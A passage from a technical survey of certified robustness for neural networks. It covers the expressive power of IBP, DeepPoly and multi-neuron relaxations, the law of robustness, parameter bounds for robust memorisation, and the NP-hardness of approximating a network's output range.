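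| Relaxation | One input, monotone | One input, convex | One input, any | Several inputs, monotone and convex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBP | yes | no | no | no |
| DeepPoly | yes | yes | open | no |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open | no |
| Multi-neuron, whole layer at once | yes | yes | yes | not covered |

The absolute value shows how DeepPoly improves on IBP. For |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1], DeepPoly bounds the two terms above by the lines (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. Their slopes cancel, so they sum to 1, the true maximum, whereas IBP gives an upper bound of 2. On a box [−r, r], the same cancellation bounds |x| above by r and 1 − |x| below by 1 − r. DeepPoly can therefore certify the three points −2, 0 and 2 from the previous section at every radius below 1, using the two-neuron network for 1 − |x|.

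Any convex piecewise linear function of one variable can take a similar form:

f(x) = b + cx + Σ γᵢ·ReLU(±(x − xᵢ)).

Each kink xᵢ has one neuron, and the slope increases by γᵢ > 0 there. A neuron can be active either to the right or to the left of its kink. Switching the active side changes b and c but not f.

Under DeepPoly, the directions the neurons face affect how precise the bounds are. With lower slope 0, every unstable neuron has a lower bound of 0, which leaves b + cx as the lower bound for f. For example, writing |x| as −x + 2·ReLU(x) gives a lower bound of −1 on [−1, 1] instead of 0. Baader and colleagues proved that among networks without the separate term cx, exactly one has a precise analysis. Its neurons face away from the minimum of f, and if the minimum is a single point with slopes on both sides, it has two neurons there, one facing each way. DeepPoly with lower slope 1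 can express the same functions, because replacing ReLU(x) with x + ReLU(−x) turns one version's bounds into the other's.

Under the triangle relaxation, every choice of directions gives a precise analysis. The convex hull of a convex function on an interval is the region between the function and the straight line joining its endpoints. Adding convex functions adds both boundaries, so the hulls of the neurons add up to the hull of f and the analysis loses no precision. A function with eleven pieces has ten kinks, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 networks of this form have a precise analysis.

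Baader and colleagues call this an exponentially larger solution space. They suggest that training with a tighter relaxation would give the optimiser more usable networks to find, although training with IBP has produced better certified networks than training with tighter relaxations. The count covers only networks of one simple form, for functions of one variable, so it is little guide to how many usable image classifiers there are.

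Multi-neuron relaxations can also express functions that rise and fall repeatedly, using one hidden layer. The output is a linear function of the hidden neurons, and a linear function has the same maximum and minimum over a set as over its convex hull. Taking the hull of the whole layer therefore doesn't loosen the output bounds. Baader and colleagues left open whether DeepPoly or the triangle relaxation can express all such functions with a deeper network.

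### The maximum of two inputs

With two inputs, every single-neuron relaxation fails on one of the simplest nonlinear functions, max(x, y). A network with one ReLU computes it:

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

On the unit square, x − y lies between −1 and 1, so the triangle relaxation bounds ReLU(x − y) above by (x − y + 1)/2. Adding y bounds y + ReLU(x − y) above by (x + y + 1)/2, which equals 3/2 at the corner (1, 1), although the function's true maximum is 1. The ReLU's input and output are both 0 at that corner, but the relaxation allows an output of 1/2.

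The failure is odd because the maximum's exact range over a box is easy to compute. The maximum never decreases when an input grows, so its values at the box's lowest and highest corners are the ends of that range.

So far this concerns one network, and a cleverer one might cancel the error. Baader and colleagues proved that none does, whatever its size. Suppose that a finite ReLU network computes max(x, y) and has a precise analysis under the triangle relaxation:

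1. **Zoom in.** The network divides the plane into finitely many regions on which it is linear. We can therefore pick a point on the diagonal x = y away from every place where another boundary crosses it. In a small enough box around this point, each neuron is either stable or switches exactly on the diagonal.
2. **Collapse the layers.** The input to each switching neuron depends only on z = x − y, is 0 at z = 0, and has one slope on each side. Applying ReLU gives another function of this kind, and so does adding several of them. Every such function equals γz + α·ReLU(z) for some γ and α. The triangle relaxation of this short form is already the convex hull, so substituting it for many layers of neurons cannot loosen the bounds.
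3. **Check what remains.** The whole network has now become a linear function of x and y plus α·ReLU(x − y). Up to a shift of coordinates, only y + ReLU(x − y) equals the maximum on both sides of the diagonal. On a box of side s centred on the diagonal, its upper bound is too high by s/2.

The original network's bound is at least as loose, so its analysis is not precise. Since the triangle relaxation is the tightest single-neuron relaxation, the result holds for all single-neuron relaxations. It does not hold for every function of several inputs, since DeepPoly bounds x + y exactly, for example.

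The error of s/2 depends on how small the box has to be, and this can differ from network to network. The theorem therefore sets no minimum error that applies to all networks. In fact the error can be as small as we like, even for a network that computes the maximum exactly. Let h be any network for max(x, y) on the unit square, and let n be a network from the interval approximation theorem whose IBP bounds are within δ of the true ones on every box. Then

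g = n + δ − ReLU(2δ − ReLU(h − n + δ))

equals h, because h and n never differ by more than δ. The part after n always stays between −δ and δ, even under IBP, so the IBP bounds of g are within 2δ of the true range on every box. The same argument works for every continuous piecewise linear function.

The theorem thus rules out an error of exactly zero on all boxes. Baader and colleagues argue that exact representation is worth studying because the approximation theorem needs ever wider networks as the error shrinks, and because IBP often fails on networks of realistic size. These are fair objections to relying on the approximation theorem in practice. But the impossibility result gives no lower bound on the size of a network with a small error, so it does not imply that certifiable classifiers must be large.

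### How a joint constraint fixes the maximum

*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2026) shows that a modest multi-neuron relaxation bounds the same one-ReLU network exactly. The ReLU takes the input a = x − y and outputs c. A second neuron in the layer passes on y and is stable because y is never negative on the unit square.

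The triangle relaxation constrains c using a alone. If y may appear in the constraints as well, the convex hull gives two new upper bounds:

c ≤ 1 − y and c ≤ a + y.

Both bounds hold whether the ReLU is on or off. If it is on, c = x − y, which is at most 1 − y and at most x = a + y. If it is off, c = 0, and 1 − y and x are both nonnegative. The first bound gives c + y ≤ 1, so the relaxation returns the exact maximum. The lower bound of 0 is also exact.

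An earlier multi-neuron method, k-ReLU, does not achieve this. The useful constraint links the unstable neuron to a stable one, but k-ReLU groups only unstable neurons. This network has just one, so k-ReLU reduces to the triangle relaxation and returns 3/2.

For more inputs, the network can compare them one after another, as in max(max(x₁, x₂), x₃). The result of the first comparison can vary independently of x₃, so the next comparison also starts from a box and the same argument applies. The argument does not depend on the unit square, so the analysis of these networks is precise for any number of inputs.

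### Filling in a set that is not convex

With one hidden layer, a multi-neuron relaxation can be exact because the output is linear in the hidden neurons. Adding a second hidden layer makes the output nonlinear in the first layer's activations, so its minimum over the convex hull of the reachable activations can occur at a point that no input produces.

Mao and colleagues give an example with two inputs between −1 and 1. The first hidden layer computes

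u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

and the remaining layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|.

The inputs to the two ReLUs sum to −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. If both neurons are on, then u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1. If only one is on, its output can reach 2 while the other stays at 0. The reachable pairs (u₁, u₂) therefore form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two line segments extending along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2).

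| Input | Hidden values | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (−1, −1) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| (−1, 1) | (0, 2) | 2 |
| (−1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| none | (1, 1) | 0 |

On the triangle the output is 2 − u₁ − u₂, which is at least 1. On the arms it equals u₁ or u₂, which is also at least 1 there, so the true minimum is 1. But any convex set that contains the tips of both arms also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the output is 0.

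A layerwise relaxation, which handles one layer at a time, cannot exclude this point later. It passes a convex set of hidden values to the next layer, whose constraints must be sound for every point in that set. The lower bound is therefore 0, even if the relaxation treats all neurons in each layer jointly and computes every convex hull exactly.

Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 raises the true minimum to 1,000 and leaves the bound at 0, so larger factors can make the error arbitrarily large. This also stretches the function's range from [1, 2] to [1,000, 2,000]. Mao and colleagues therefore prove a stronger result, that the computed range can be any number of times as wide as the true one. They build a network whose output stays close to zero on the reachable set and becomes large only in the region that the convex hull adds.

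A relaxation that takes the convex hull over all the layers at once is exact by definition, but one that can span only a fixed fraction of the layers is inexact for some network. The proof separates the two halves of the example with layers that copy their input, adding enough of them that no single constraint reaches from one half to the other. The example has five layers if weighted sums and ReLUs count separately. For a relaxation that can span 90% of the layers, adding 55 copying layers is enough, because it can then span only 54 of the 60 layers and cannot link the two halves directly.

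Mao and colleagues call this the universal convex barrier and extend it to activations such as the sigmoid and tanh. Every relaxation short of the full convex hull gives inexact bounds for some network, but it may give exact bounds for a different network that computes the same function.

### Rewriting the network

Mao and colleagues showed that any ReLU network can be rewritten for any fixed convex set of inputs with flat sides, such as a single box, so that the best layerwise relaxation gives exact bounds. The rewritten network computes the same function on that set and needs only polynomially many extra neurons.

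Their original idea was to add neurons that copy the inputs into every hidden layer, so that the last layer still has access to them. Copies alone are not enough, as a network from their own impossibility proof shows. For x between −1 and 1, it computes

2|x| + 2|ReLU(x) − 1/2|,

which has a minimum of 1. Its first hidden layer contains x + 1, a shifted copy of the input, and ReLU(x). These hidden values are (0, 0) at x = −1 and (2, 1) at x = 1. The convex hull contains the midpoint (1, 1/2), where the output is 0. Any further copies of x simply take the value 0 at this midpoint, so they do not exclude it.

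Clipping the output does prove the theorem, with two extra neurons per output. In the example with the two arms, the output f always lies between 1 and 2, so the network

2 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(f − 1))

computes the same function. The inner ReLU removes everything below 1 and the outer one everything above 2. The relaxation may still allow f = 0, but the final bounds are exactly [1, 2].

Clipping doesn't help with verification, because we have to know the true minimum and maximum of f before we can build the new network. It also works with IBP, because the two ReLUs cut off any excess, however loose the bounds on f are. So the theorem by itself does not show that multi-neuron relaxations can express more than weaker ones, although Mao and colleagues contrast it with the impossibility result for max(x, y).

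The rewriting theorem chooses a network for a set of inputs fixed in advance, whereas a precise analysis needs one network that works for every box. For example, clipping y + ReLU(x − y) at 0 and 1 makes its bounds exact on the unit square. But on the smaller square where both inputs lie between 0 and 1/2, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 3/4, while the exact bound is 1/2.

A multi-neuron relaxation bounds the network for max(x, y) exactly on every box, but no single-neuron relaxation can do this for any network that computes max(x, y). The rewriting theorem does not determine whether every piecewise linear function of several inputs has a network that a multi-neuron relaxation bounds exactly on every box.

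### Splitting instead of rewriting

A verifier can also split the input set without changing the network. If each piece is convex and its image stays convex through every layer, taking convex hulls adds no points, so the best layerwise relaxation is exact on each piece.

Splitting the input region into smaller boxes may never make IBP's bounds exact. With the network y + ReLU(x − y) on the unit square, some box always contains the corner (1, 1). If the lowest value of y in that box is q < 1, IBP's upper bound is 1 + (1 − q), which is above the true maximum of 1.

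Tighter relaxations can split on the state of a neuron instead, with one case where it is on and one where it is off. Mao and colleagues compare the number of cases needed for a network that finds the maximum of d inputs by successive comparisons. A multi-neuron relaxation needs no splits, while they calculate that single-neuron relaxations need 2^(d−1) cases, or 512 for ten inputs. That figure assumes that the verifier splits on the earliest comparison first. If it starts with the last comparison, the case where the last input is largest needs no further splits, because the output is that input. Ten cases are then enough for ten inputs, so the multi-neuron relaxation still has an advantage in this example, but the advantage need not be exponential.

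They also state that single-neuron relaxations always need at least as many cases as the network has patterns of active neurons. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is a counterexample, since the triangle relaxation bounds it exactly without splitting into cases.

Joint constraints take longer to compute, so they save time overall only if they reduce the number of cases enough to offset the extra work on each one. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) proposes using a heuristic to select a small subset of neurons and computing joint bounds only for those. Verifiers already use multi-neuron relaxations, but certified training has so far relied on single-neuron ones. Mao and colleagues suggest that training with joint constraints might work better, but leave the algorithms to future work.

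## What robust classification requires of any network

A network can be proved robust only if it is robust, so a certifiable network must meet every requirement that robustness places on networks in general. Making the proof possible may add further requirements.

### Two classes that lie apart

Let A and B be two classes of inputs, with every point of A at least 2r away from every point of B. Write d(x, A) for the distance from x to the nearest point of A, and classify x by the sign of

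f(x) = (d(x, B) − d(x, A))/2.

If x moves by some distance, d(x, A) and d(x, B) each change by at most that distance, so f is 1-Lipschitz. At a point of A, d(x, A) is zero and d(x, B) is at least 2r, so f is at least r. At a point of B, f is at most −r. The certified radius for a two-class problem is |f|, so f classifies every point of A and B correctly and certifies each at radius r, in the norm used to measure the distances.

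No classifier can do this if a point of A and a point of B are less than 2r apart, because their midpoint is within r of both and can have only one label.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) proves that the same idea works for any number of classes if the classifier picks the nearest class, and concludes that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict. The density theorems imply that norm-constrained networks (and, in the ℓ∞ norm, ReLU networks under IBP) can certify nearly the whole radius r on a bounded set. Certification therefore need not reduce accuracy when the classes are separated, though it may require a larger network.

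### Samples and populations

Yang and colleagues measured the distance between classes in four image datasets, using the ℓ∞ norm and pixel values from 0 to 1. For each training and test image, they found the closest training image with a different label. SVHN contains photos of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains some of the classes of ImageNet, a large photo collection. The last column is half the smallest distance between training images with different labels, which is the largest radius at which any classifier can be robust on the whole training set.

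| Dataset | Usual perturbation size | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Largest possible radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.368 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The figures leave out a few faulty images, such as an SVHN picture that appears twice with different labels. In every dataset the largest possible radius is larger than the usual perturbation size, 1.5 times as large for SVHN and 18 times for Restricted ImageNet. So for each training set there is a function that labels all the remaining images correctly and certifies them at the usual radius.

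Separation between the classes in a sample of images does not show that a robust rule exists for the whole population. In high dimensions, random points are usually far apart whatever their labels. Suppose we draw n points at random from the unit sphere in d dimensions and label each by a coin flip. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, note that the points are almost certainly at least 1 apart in ℓ2 distance, provided that n grows no faster than a power of d. A classifier based on distance to the sample points then fits the sample perfectly and certifies it at radius 1/2, but no classifier is right more than half the time on new points, because their labels are also coin flips.

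Yang and colleagues also caution that images of different classes may come very close to each other in the full population, and that the test sets only suggest such pairs are rare. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues instead from human vision that a robust rule exists for many tasks, because people label images accurately and small perturbations do not affect their judgement.

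Even if a robust rule exists, it may be impossible to learn from the available examples. The same paper describes a family of data distributions that each have a perfectly robust classifier. A learning algorithm can find a linear classifier with 100% ordinary accuracy for each distribution, but not necessarily a robust one. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) proves that learning a robust linear classifier on separated data can require a number of examples proportional to the dimension, even when the number needed for ordinary learning does not depend on the dimension. This requirement applies whether or not the classifier's robustness is certified.

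### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke proved a lower bound on the number of parameters a model needs to fit noisy labels smoothly. Their law of robustness concerns n training examples with inputs in d dimensions and labels between −1 and 1. It has three main assumptions:

- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that every Lipschitz function is close to its average on almost all inputs. For a function f with Lipschitz constant L, the probability of a deviation of t or more is at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c is a constant. The uniform distribution on the unit sphere has this property.
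- The labels are noisy. Their average variance for a given input is σ² > 0.
- The model has p parameters of at most polynomial size, and its output is a Lipschitz function of them.

With high probability, every such model whose mean squared training error is at most σ² − ε then has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at least about

(ε/σ)·√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. Fitting n labels by any means typically takes about n parameters. Fitting them with a Lipschitz constant of order 1 takes about nd.

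To see why, suppose the labels are coin flips between −1 and 1, and choose a function f with Lipschitz constant L before looking at the data. At least one of the two labels differs from the average of f by 1 or more. By isoperimetry, f takes that value with probability at most about exp(−d/L²), ignoring constants. About half of the examples have that label, so f fits the whole sample with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). If the model can represent M different functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most M times as large, so a fit is likely only if log M is at least about nd/L². Rounding p bounded parameters to a fine grid leaves about exp(p) functions, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, so p must be at least about nd/L².

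The bound is nearly the best possible. On the sphere, we can put a cone of radius 1/2 around each example, with its label as the height. The cones do not overlap, so their sum fits every label and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2. Describing this function takes n(d + 1) numbers, namely the coordinates and label of each example.

### What the law implies for images

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 pixel values each, so nd is about 1.5 × 10⁸. This parameter count is probably too high, because photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law also holds with an effective dimension in place of d, and they cite estimates of slightly over 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. If CIFAR-10 had an effective dimension of 40, the parameter count would fall to 2 million.

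For MNIST, Bubeck and Sellke consider effective dimensions between 15 and 150, which gives an estimate of 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. In an earlier experiment with adversarial training, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to about 90% at 2 × 10⁵ parameters and reached about 95% at 3 × 10⁶. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison between their estimate and these results highly speculative, partly because the experiment used the ℓ∞ norm and measured robust accuracy on test images.

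The law's constraint also depends on the certified radius. The count nd applies to a Lipschitz constant of about 1 on inputs of length about 1. If a CIFAR-10 image differs from the average image by about 0.25 in each pixel value, the difference has an ℓ2 length of about 14. The common benchmark radius of 36/255, or 0.14, is 1% of that length. After the images are rescaled to length 1, a score that fits the labels ±1 can certify this radius with L = 100. Then nd/L² is about 15,000, which is less than the number of images, so the law hardly constrains networks at the radii that ℓ2 benchmarks use.

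It also does not apply to networks that stop fitting once they reach the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke tentatively interpret this level as the error of good ordinary models, which is a few per cent for MNIST.

The factor d depends on how strongly the data concentrate. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) studies inputs with heavier tails, for which the probability of a deviation falls only exponentially with its size. The original bound still holds if the model has few enough parameters per example. For larger models, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant falls to about n√d/p, so a constant of order 1 requires only about n√d parameters, or 2.8 million for CIFAR-10. Peter shows that the bound does weaken in this way for some distributions. For arbitrary bounded data, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) gives a lower bound of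 about √(n/p), which does not contain d.

The limit on parameter size is also necessary in general. A single real number with unlimited digits can encode a choice among a huge number of functions, and Bubeck and Sellke use this to construct three-layer networks that violate the law. The law holds without this limit for two-layer networks with ReLU or another piecewise linear activation. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved that such a network with m neurons has a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(n/m), up to a logarithmic factor. Kinks on different hyperplanes cannot cancel, so a small Lipschitz constant limits the size of every kink. If the inputs are well separated and the dimension is high, 2n ReLU neurons are enough for a constant of order 1.

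### Robust classifiers with steep scores

The law of robustness bounds the true Lipschitz constant from below, so it applies to every network with a small Lipschitz constant, including all norm-constrained networks, whether or not anyone can compute an upper bound on that constant. The known lower bound is slightly stronger for norm-constrained networks. Bubeck and Sellke's general bound for networks with D layers is √(nd/(Dp)), but the factor D nearly disappears if the product of the layer norms is bounded. They know of no example in which the extra depth helps.

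However, a robust classifier can have a large Lipschitz constant if its score is steep only in the gap between the classes. For example, if two classes are 2r apart, a score can stay at 1 within 0.9r of one class and at −1 within 0.9r of the other, and fall from 1 to −1 over the 0.2r in between. Its slope there is 10/r, ten times that of f/r, which equals ±1 at the two closest points.

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore replace the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. They assume isoperimetry, a finite set of possible classifiers and some regularity conditions, and that even the best classifier in the set makes errors on the population. With high probability, any classifier whose training error is lower than that best error rate by a fixed amount then has an average distance of at most about √(p/(nd))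 when d is large. Here p is the logarithm of the number of possible classifiers and is at least n. A network with 16-bit weights meets the finiteness condition, with p at most about 11 times the number of weights. A large average distance again requires p to be of order nd, and this result covers every robust classifier, certifiable or not.

A model that fits noisy labels robustly still performs worse on new inputs than on its training inputs. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound on the difference. If an L-Lipschitz model has squared training error E, perturbations of size t can raise that error to at most (√E + Lt)². On new data, the expected squared error is at least the label noise variance σ², even without perturbations. With σ² = 0.25, E = 0.16 and Lt = 0.05, the error is at most 0.2025 on perturbed training inputs and at least 0.25 on new ones.

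### Fitting a sample robustly

Results on robust memorisation concern how many parameters a ReLU network needs to fit any N examples while keeping its answer constant within some radius of each. They do not assume noise or any particular distribution. The number of parameters depends on ρ, the ratio of this radius to the largest possible one, which is half the distance between the classes.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) showed in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* that about √N parameters are enough without robustness. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, determined how this number grows with ρ in the ℓ2 norm. The examples in the table use CIFAR-10's N = 50,000 and d = 3,072 and ignore constants and logarithmic factors.

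| Ratio ρ | Sufficient number of parameters | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| up to 1/(5N√d) | √N | 220 at ρ = 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| up to 1/(5√d) | N·d^(1/4)·ρ^(1/2) | 22,000 at ρ = 0.0036 |
| above 1/(5√d) | N·d²·ρ⁴ | 4 × 10⁹ at ρ = 0.3 |

In the middle row, the network may fail on an arbitrarily small fraction of each ball. The table leaves out the parameters that connect the network to its d inputs.

Kim and colleagues also give lower bounds that apply to every robust ReLU network. The most important is that, for some dataset, the first hidden layer needs at least ρ²·min(N − 1, d) neurons. In one such dataset, one class is the origin and the other is the d unit vectors along the coordinate axes. The classes are 1 apart, so each ball has radius ρ/2. If the first layer has m < d neurons, there is a subspace of at least d − m dimensions along which an input can move without changing any first-layer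 value. The average squared distance from the unit vectors to this subspace is at most m/d, so at least one of them lies within √(m/d) of it. If √(m/d) were smaller than ρ, some point in that vector's ball and some point in the origin's ball would produce the same first-layer values, and the network would give them the same output. Robust classification therefore requires m ≥ ρ²d.

At ρ = 0.3 with the CIFAR-10 figures, this means about 280 neurons and 850,000 parameters, far below the 4 × 10⁹ known to be enough. In the ℓ∞ norm, the first layer needs at least min(N − 1, d) neurons for every ρ above 1/2.

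Very narrow networks also lose robustness as the sample grows. Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025), in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, proved that if the width k is fixed and smaller than d, the guaranteed ratio shrinks at least as fast as N^(−2/k), up to a constant. Keeping the ratio independent of N requires a width of order log N, which is also sufficient if the ratio is below roughly 1/√d.

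These upper bounds do not come with certificates, but for the ℓ∞ norm we can adapt the pyramid construction for MaxMin networks. If the classes are 2r apart, put a pyramid at each training example instead of each grid point:

F(x) = the smallest value of ±r + ‖x − xᵢ‖_∞ over all examples xᵢ,

with +r for one class and −r for the other. F is 1-Lipschitz and equals exactly r or −r at each example, so it certifies the full radius r. A norm-constrained MaxMin network can process the examples in sequence with a width proportional to d and about log₂ d layers per example. This takes about Nd² parameters, up to logarithmic factors, as many as Kim and colleagues need for ordinary ReLU networks in the ℓ2 norm when ρ is close to 1. So for large radii, the known constructions with and without a certificate have about the same size.

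For tiny radii, certification through norm constraints requires more parameters. Vardi and colleagues proved that networks with only √N parameters must store many labels in the digits of each weight to fit every possible labelling of N examples. Norm-constrained networks cannot use such bit extraction, so by the counting argument for MaxMin networks they need about N parameters of polynomially bounded size, up to logarithmic factors. For 50,000 examples, this is roughly 50,000 parameters instead of 220. The argument does not cover IBP, which allows steep layers.

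### Classifying the whole population robustly

A network that robustly fits its training set may still fail on new inputs. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) compares the network sizes needed to robustly classify the training set and the whole population. If the perturbation radius is less than half the largest possible one, about Nd non-zero weights are enough to robustly fit N separated examples in d dimensions. For the whole population, the number of weights needed can be exponential in d.

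Some separated classes require exponentially many parameters even for ordinary classification, so robustness is not the cause. Li and colleagues therefore consider classes that a single hyperplane separates, which are easy to classify without robustness. They prove that robust classification of these classes can still require a network of exponential size.

One example is a grid of points on the plane where the last coordinate equals 1/2. Each point moves up or down by a tiny amount, and its label records the direction. An ordinary classifier only has to check whether the last coordinate is above 1/2. But a perturbation can push each point back onto the plane, where the last coordinate no longer indicates the label. A robust classifier must therefore output the correct label at every grid point, and the labels can form any pattern. The number of points that ReLU networks of a given size can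 label in every possible way is at most polynomial in the number of parameters. The grid has exponentially many points, so some patterns require an exponentially large network, even if the classifier may make errors on a small constant fraction of the points.

The bound applies to every robust network, certifiable or not, and to any model whose capacity in this sense is polynomial in its number of parameters. Requiring a certificate does not make the exponential growth worse. Li and colleagues prove their upper bound by approximating a distance-based classifier, which takes about ((1 − c)r)^(−d) parameters for a radius of c·r. MaxMin networks with one pyramid per grid point can approximate such a classifier in the ℓ∞ norm with the same exponent and also provide a certificate.

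Li and colleagues conjecture that limited expressive power, rather than the training algorithm, explains why robust accuracy drops on test images. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to the training methods. The grid example does not show which explanation is right, because its labels follow no rule. With CIFAR-10's ℓ∞ separation of 0.212, the grid would have four positions per coordinate and more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰ arbitrarily labelled points. If a photograph's label depends on a few recognisable features, a much smaller network may be enough.

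Li and colleagues also show that if the data lie on a suitably regular k-dimensional surface, a network whose size is exponential in roughly k instead of d is enough, and that exponential growth in k is unavoidable in the worst case. Their lower bound is of order (s·√(d/k))^(−k/2), where s is the ℓ∞ distance between the classes. For MNIST, with s = 0.737, d = 784 and k = 10, this is less than one parameter, ignoring constants, so it does not rule out small robust networks for handwritten digits.

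## The difficulty of constructing a certifiable network

Suppose someone has a robust network and wants another one that makes the same decisions and that IBP can certify. Interval universal approximation guarantees that such a network exists, but the known construction can take exponentially many rectangles, even if the original network is small. Wang and colleagues proved that no efficient construction works for every network, unless widely held beliefs about computational complexity are wrong.

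### NP, coNP and Δ₂

An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of its input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that efficient algorithms can solve. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that an efficient algorithm can check, and coNP contains those for which every "no" answer has such a proof. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for every problem in NP.

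The standard example is 3-SAT. Its input is a list of clauses such as X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ ¬X₃, which means "X₁ or X₂ or not X₃". The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. Such an assignment is a short proof that the answer is yes, so 3-SAT is in NP. The opposite question, whether no assignment satisfies every clause, is in coNP.

Wang and colleagues define Δ₂ as the class of problems that can be stated both as "there is a u such that every v passes an efficient check" and as "for every u there is a v that passes an efficient check". Δ₂ contains both NP and coNP. (Textbooks usually use the name for a class that may be smaller, the problems that an efficient algorithm could solve if it got instant answers to questions in NP.) A problem is Δ₂-intermediate if it is in Δ₂ and is at least as hard as every problem in NP and coNP.

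### The range approximation problem

Let f be a network whose m inputs and single output all lie between 0 and 1, and let l and u be its true minimum and maximum. Given a tolerance δ, the range approximation problem is to find numbers a ≤ b with

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ [a, b] ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ].

This is the condition from the interval approximation theorem, applied to only one box, the whole input cube. Any method of finding a and b is allowed.

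If δ is at least 1/2, the answer a = b = 1/2 is correct for any network. Wang and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard and coNP-hard for every δ below 1/2. Many NP-hard optimisation problems become easy if a rough answer is enough, but this one is still NP-hard with a tolerance of 0.49.

### Turning a formula into a network

The proof turns a 3-SAT formula with k clauses into a network with one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. A negated variable becomes 1 − x. The network uses three ramps, each of which takes two ReLU neurons:

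- t₁ is −0.2 up to 0.6 and 0.5 from 0.7 onwards.
- t₂ is −1 up to 0 and 1/k from 0.1 onwards.
- t₃ is 0 up to 0 and 1 from 0.5 onwards.

The network applies t₁ to the three terms of each clause and adds the results. It then applies t₂ to each of these sums, adds the outputs, and applies t₃ to the total. A clause with at least one true term has a sum of at least 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.1, so it contributes 1/k. A clause with no true term contributes −1, which outweighs all the positive contributions together.

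Take the formula (X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ ¬X₃) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ ¬X₂ ∨ X₃), which has three variables and two clauses:

| Input | Clause sums | After t₂ | Total | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | −0.6 and 1.5 | −1 and 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | −0.6 and −0.6 | −1 and −1 | −2 | 0 |

The first input satisfies the formula and the second violates its first clause. The third is not an assignment, and the proof must show that such inputs cannot produce a high output by being half true and half false. This holds because t₁ rises above −0.2 only if a term exceeds 0.6, and x and 1 − x cannot both exceed 0.6. So if the output is positive at some input, rounding every coordinate above 0.6 to 1 and the others to 0 gives a satisfying assignment.

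There are eight possible clauses that contain all three variables, one for each pattern of negations. If the formula includes all eight, every assignment violates exactly one of them. The total is then 7/8 − 1 = −1/8 at every assignment, and the network is 0 on the whole cube.

For every formula, the network's maximum is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and 0 if it is not. Its minimum is always 0, because the network outputs 0 at the centre of the cube. With δ = 0.4, a correct b is at least 0.6 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 0.4 if it is not, so an efficient algorithm for range approximation would solve 3-SAT efficiently. The same argument works for every δ below 1/2. Wang and colleagues leave enough slack in the three ramps for the construction to work with any squashable activation.

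To prove coNP-hardness, they encode a second type of formula and ask whether it is true under every assignment. Subtracting the network above from 1 also works, because the new network's minimum is 1 exactly when the original formula has no satisfying assignment.

The problem is not much harder than this. If inputs have finite precision and the network runs in polynomial time, deciding whether the output ever reaches a given value, such as 0.5, is in NP. Binary search finds the maximum to within 0.1 after three such questions, and the minimum after three more. Range approximation is therefore in Δ₂ under either definition.

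### Why an efficient converter would solve 3-SAT

Suppose a converter took any network f and returned, in polynomial time, a network whose IBP bounds are within some δ < 1/2 of f's true range on every box. The new network would have polynomial size, because the converter has only polynomial time to output it. Running IBP once on the whole cube would then give a and b, so the converter would let us solve range approximation, and therefore 3-SAT, in polynomial time. The same argument applies to any tighter relaxation whose bounds take polynomial time to compute.

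The argument also works for a converter that preserves only decisions. Let an output of at least 0.5 mean one class and a lower output the other, and suppose IBP can certify the converted network wherever the original was robust. To test whether a formula is satisfiable, we convert its network and run IBP at the centre of the cube with ℓ∞ radius 1/2. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the original network is constant, so IBP succeeds. If it is satisfiable, the decision changes somewhere in the cube, so IBP must fail because it is sound. Small radii are no easier, since a network can first stretch a small box to fill the cube.

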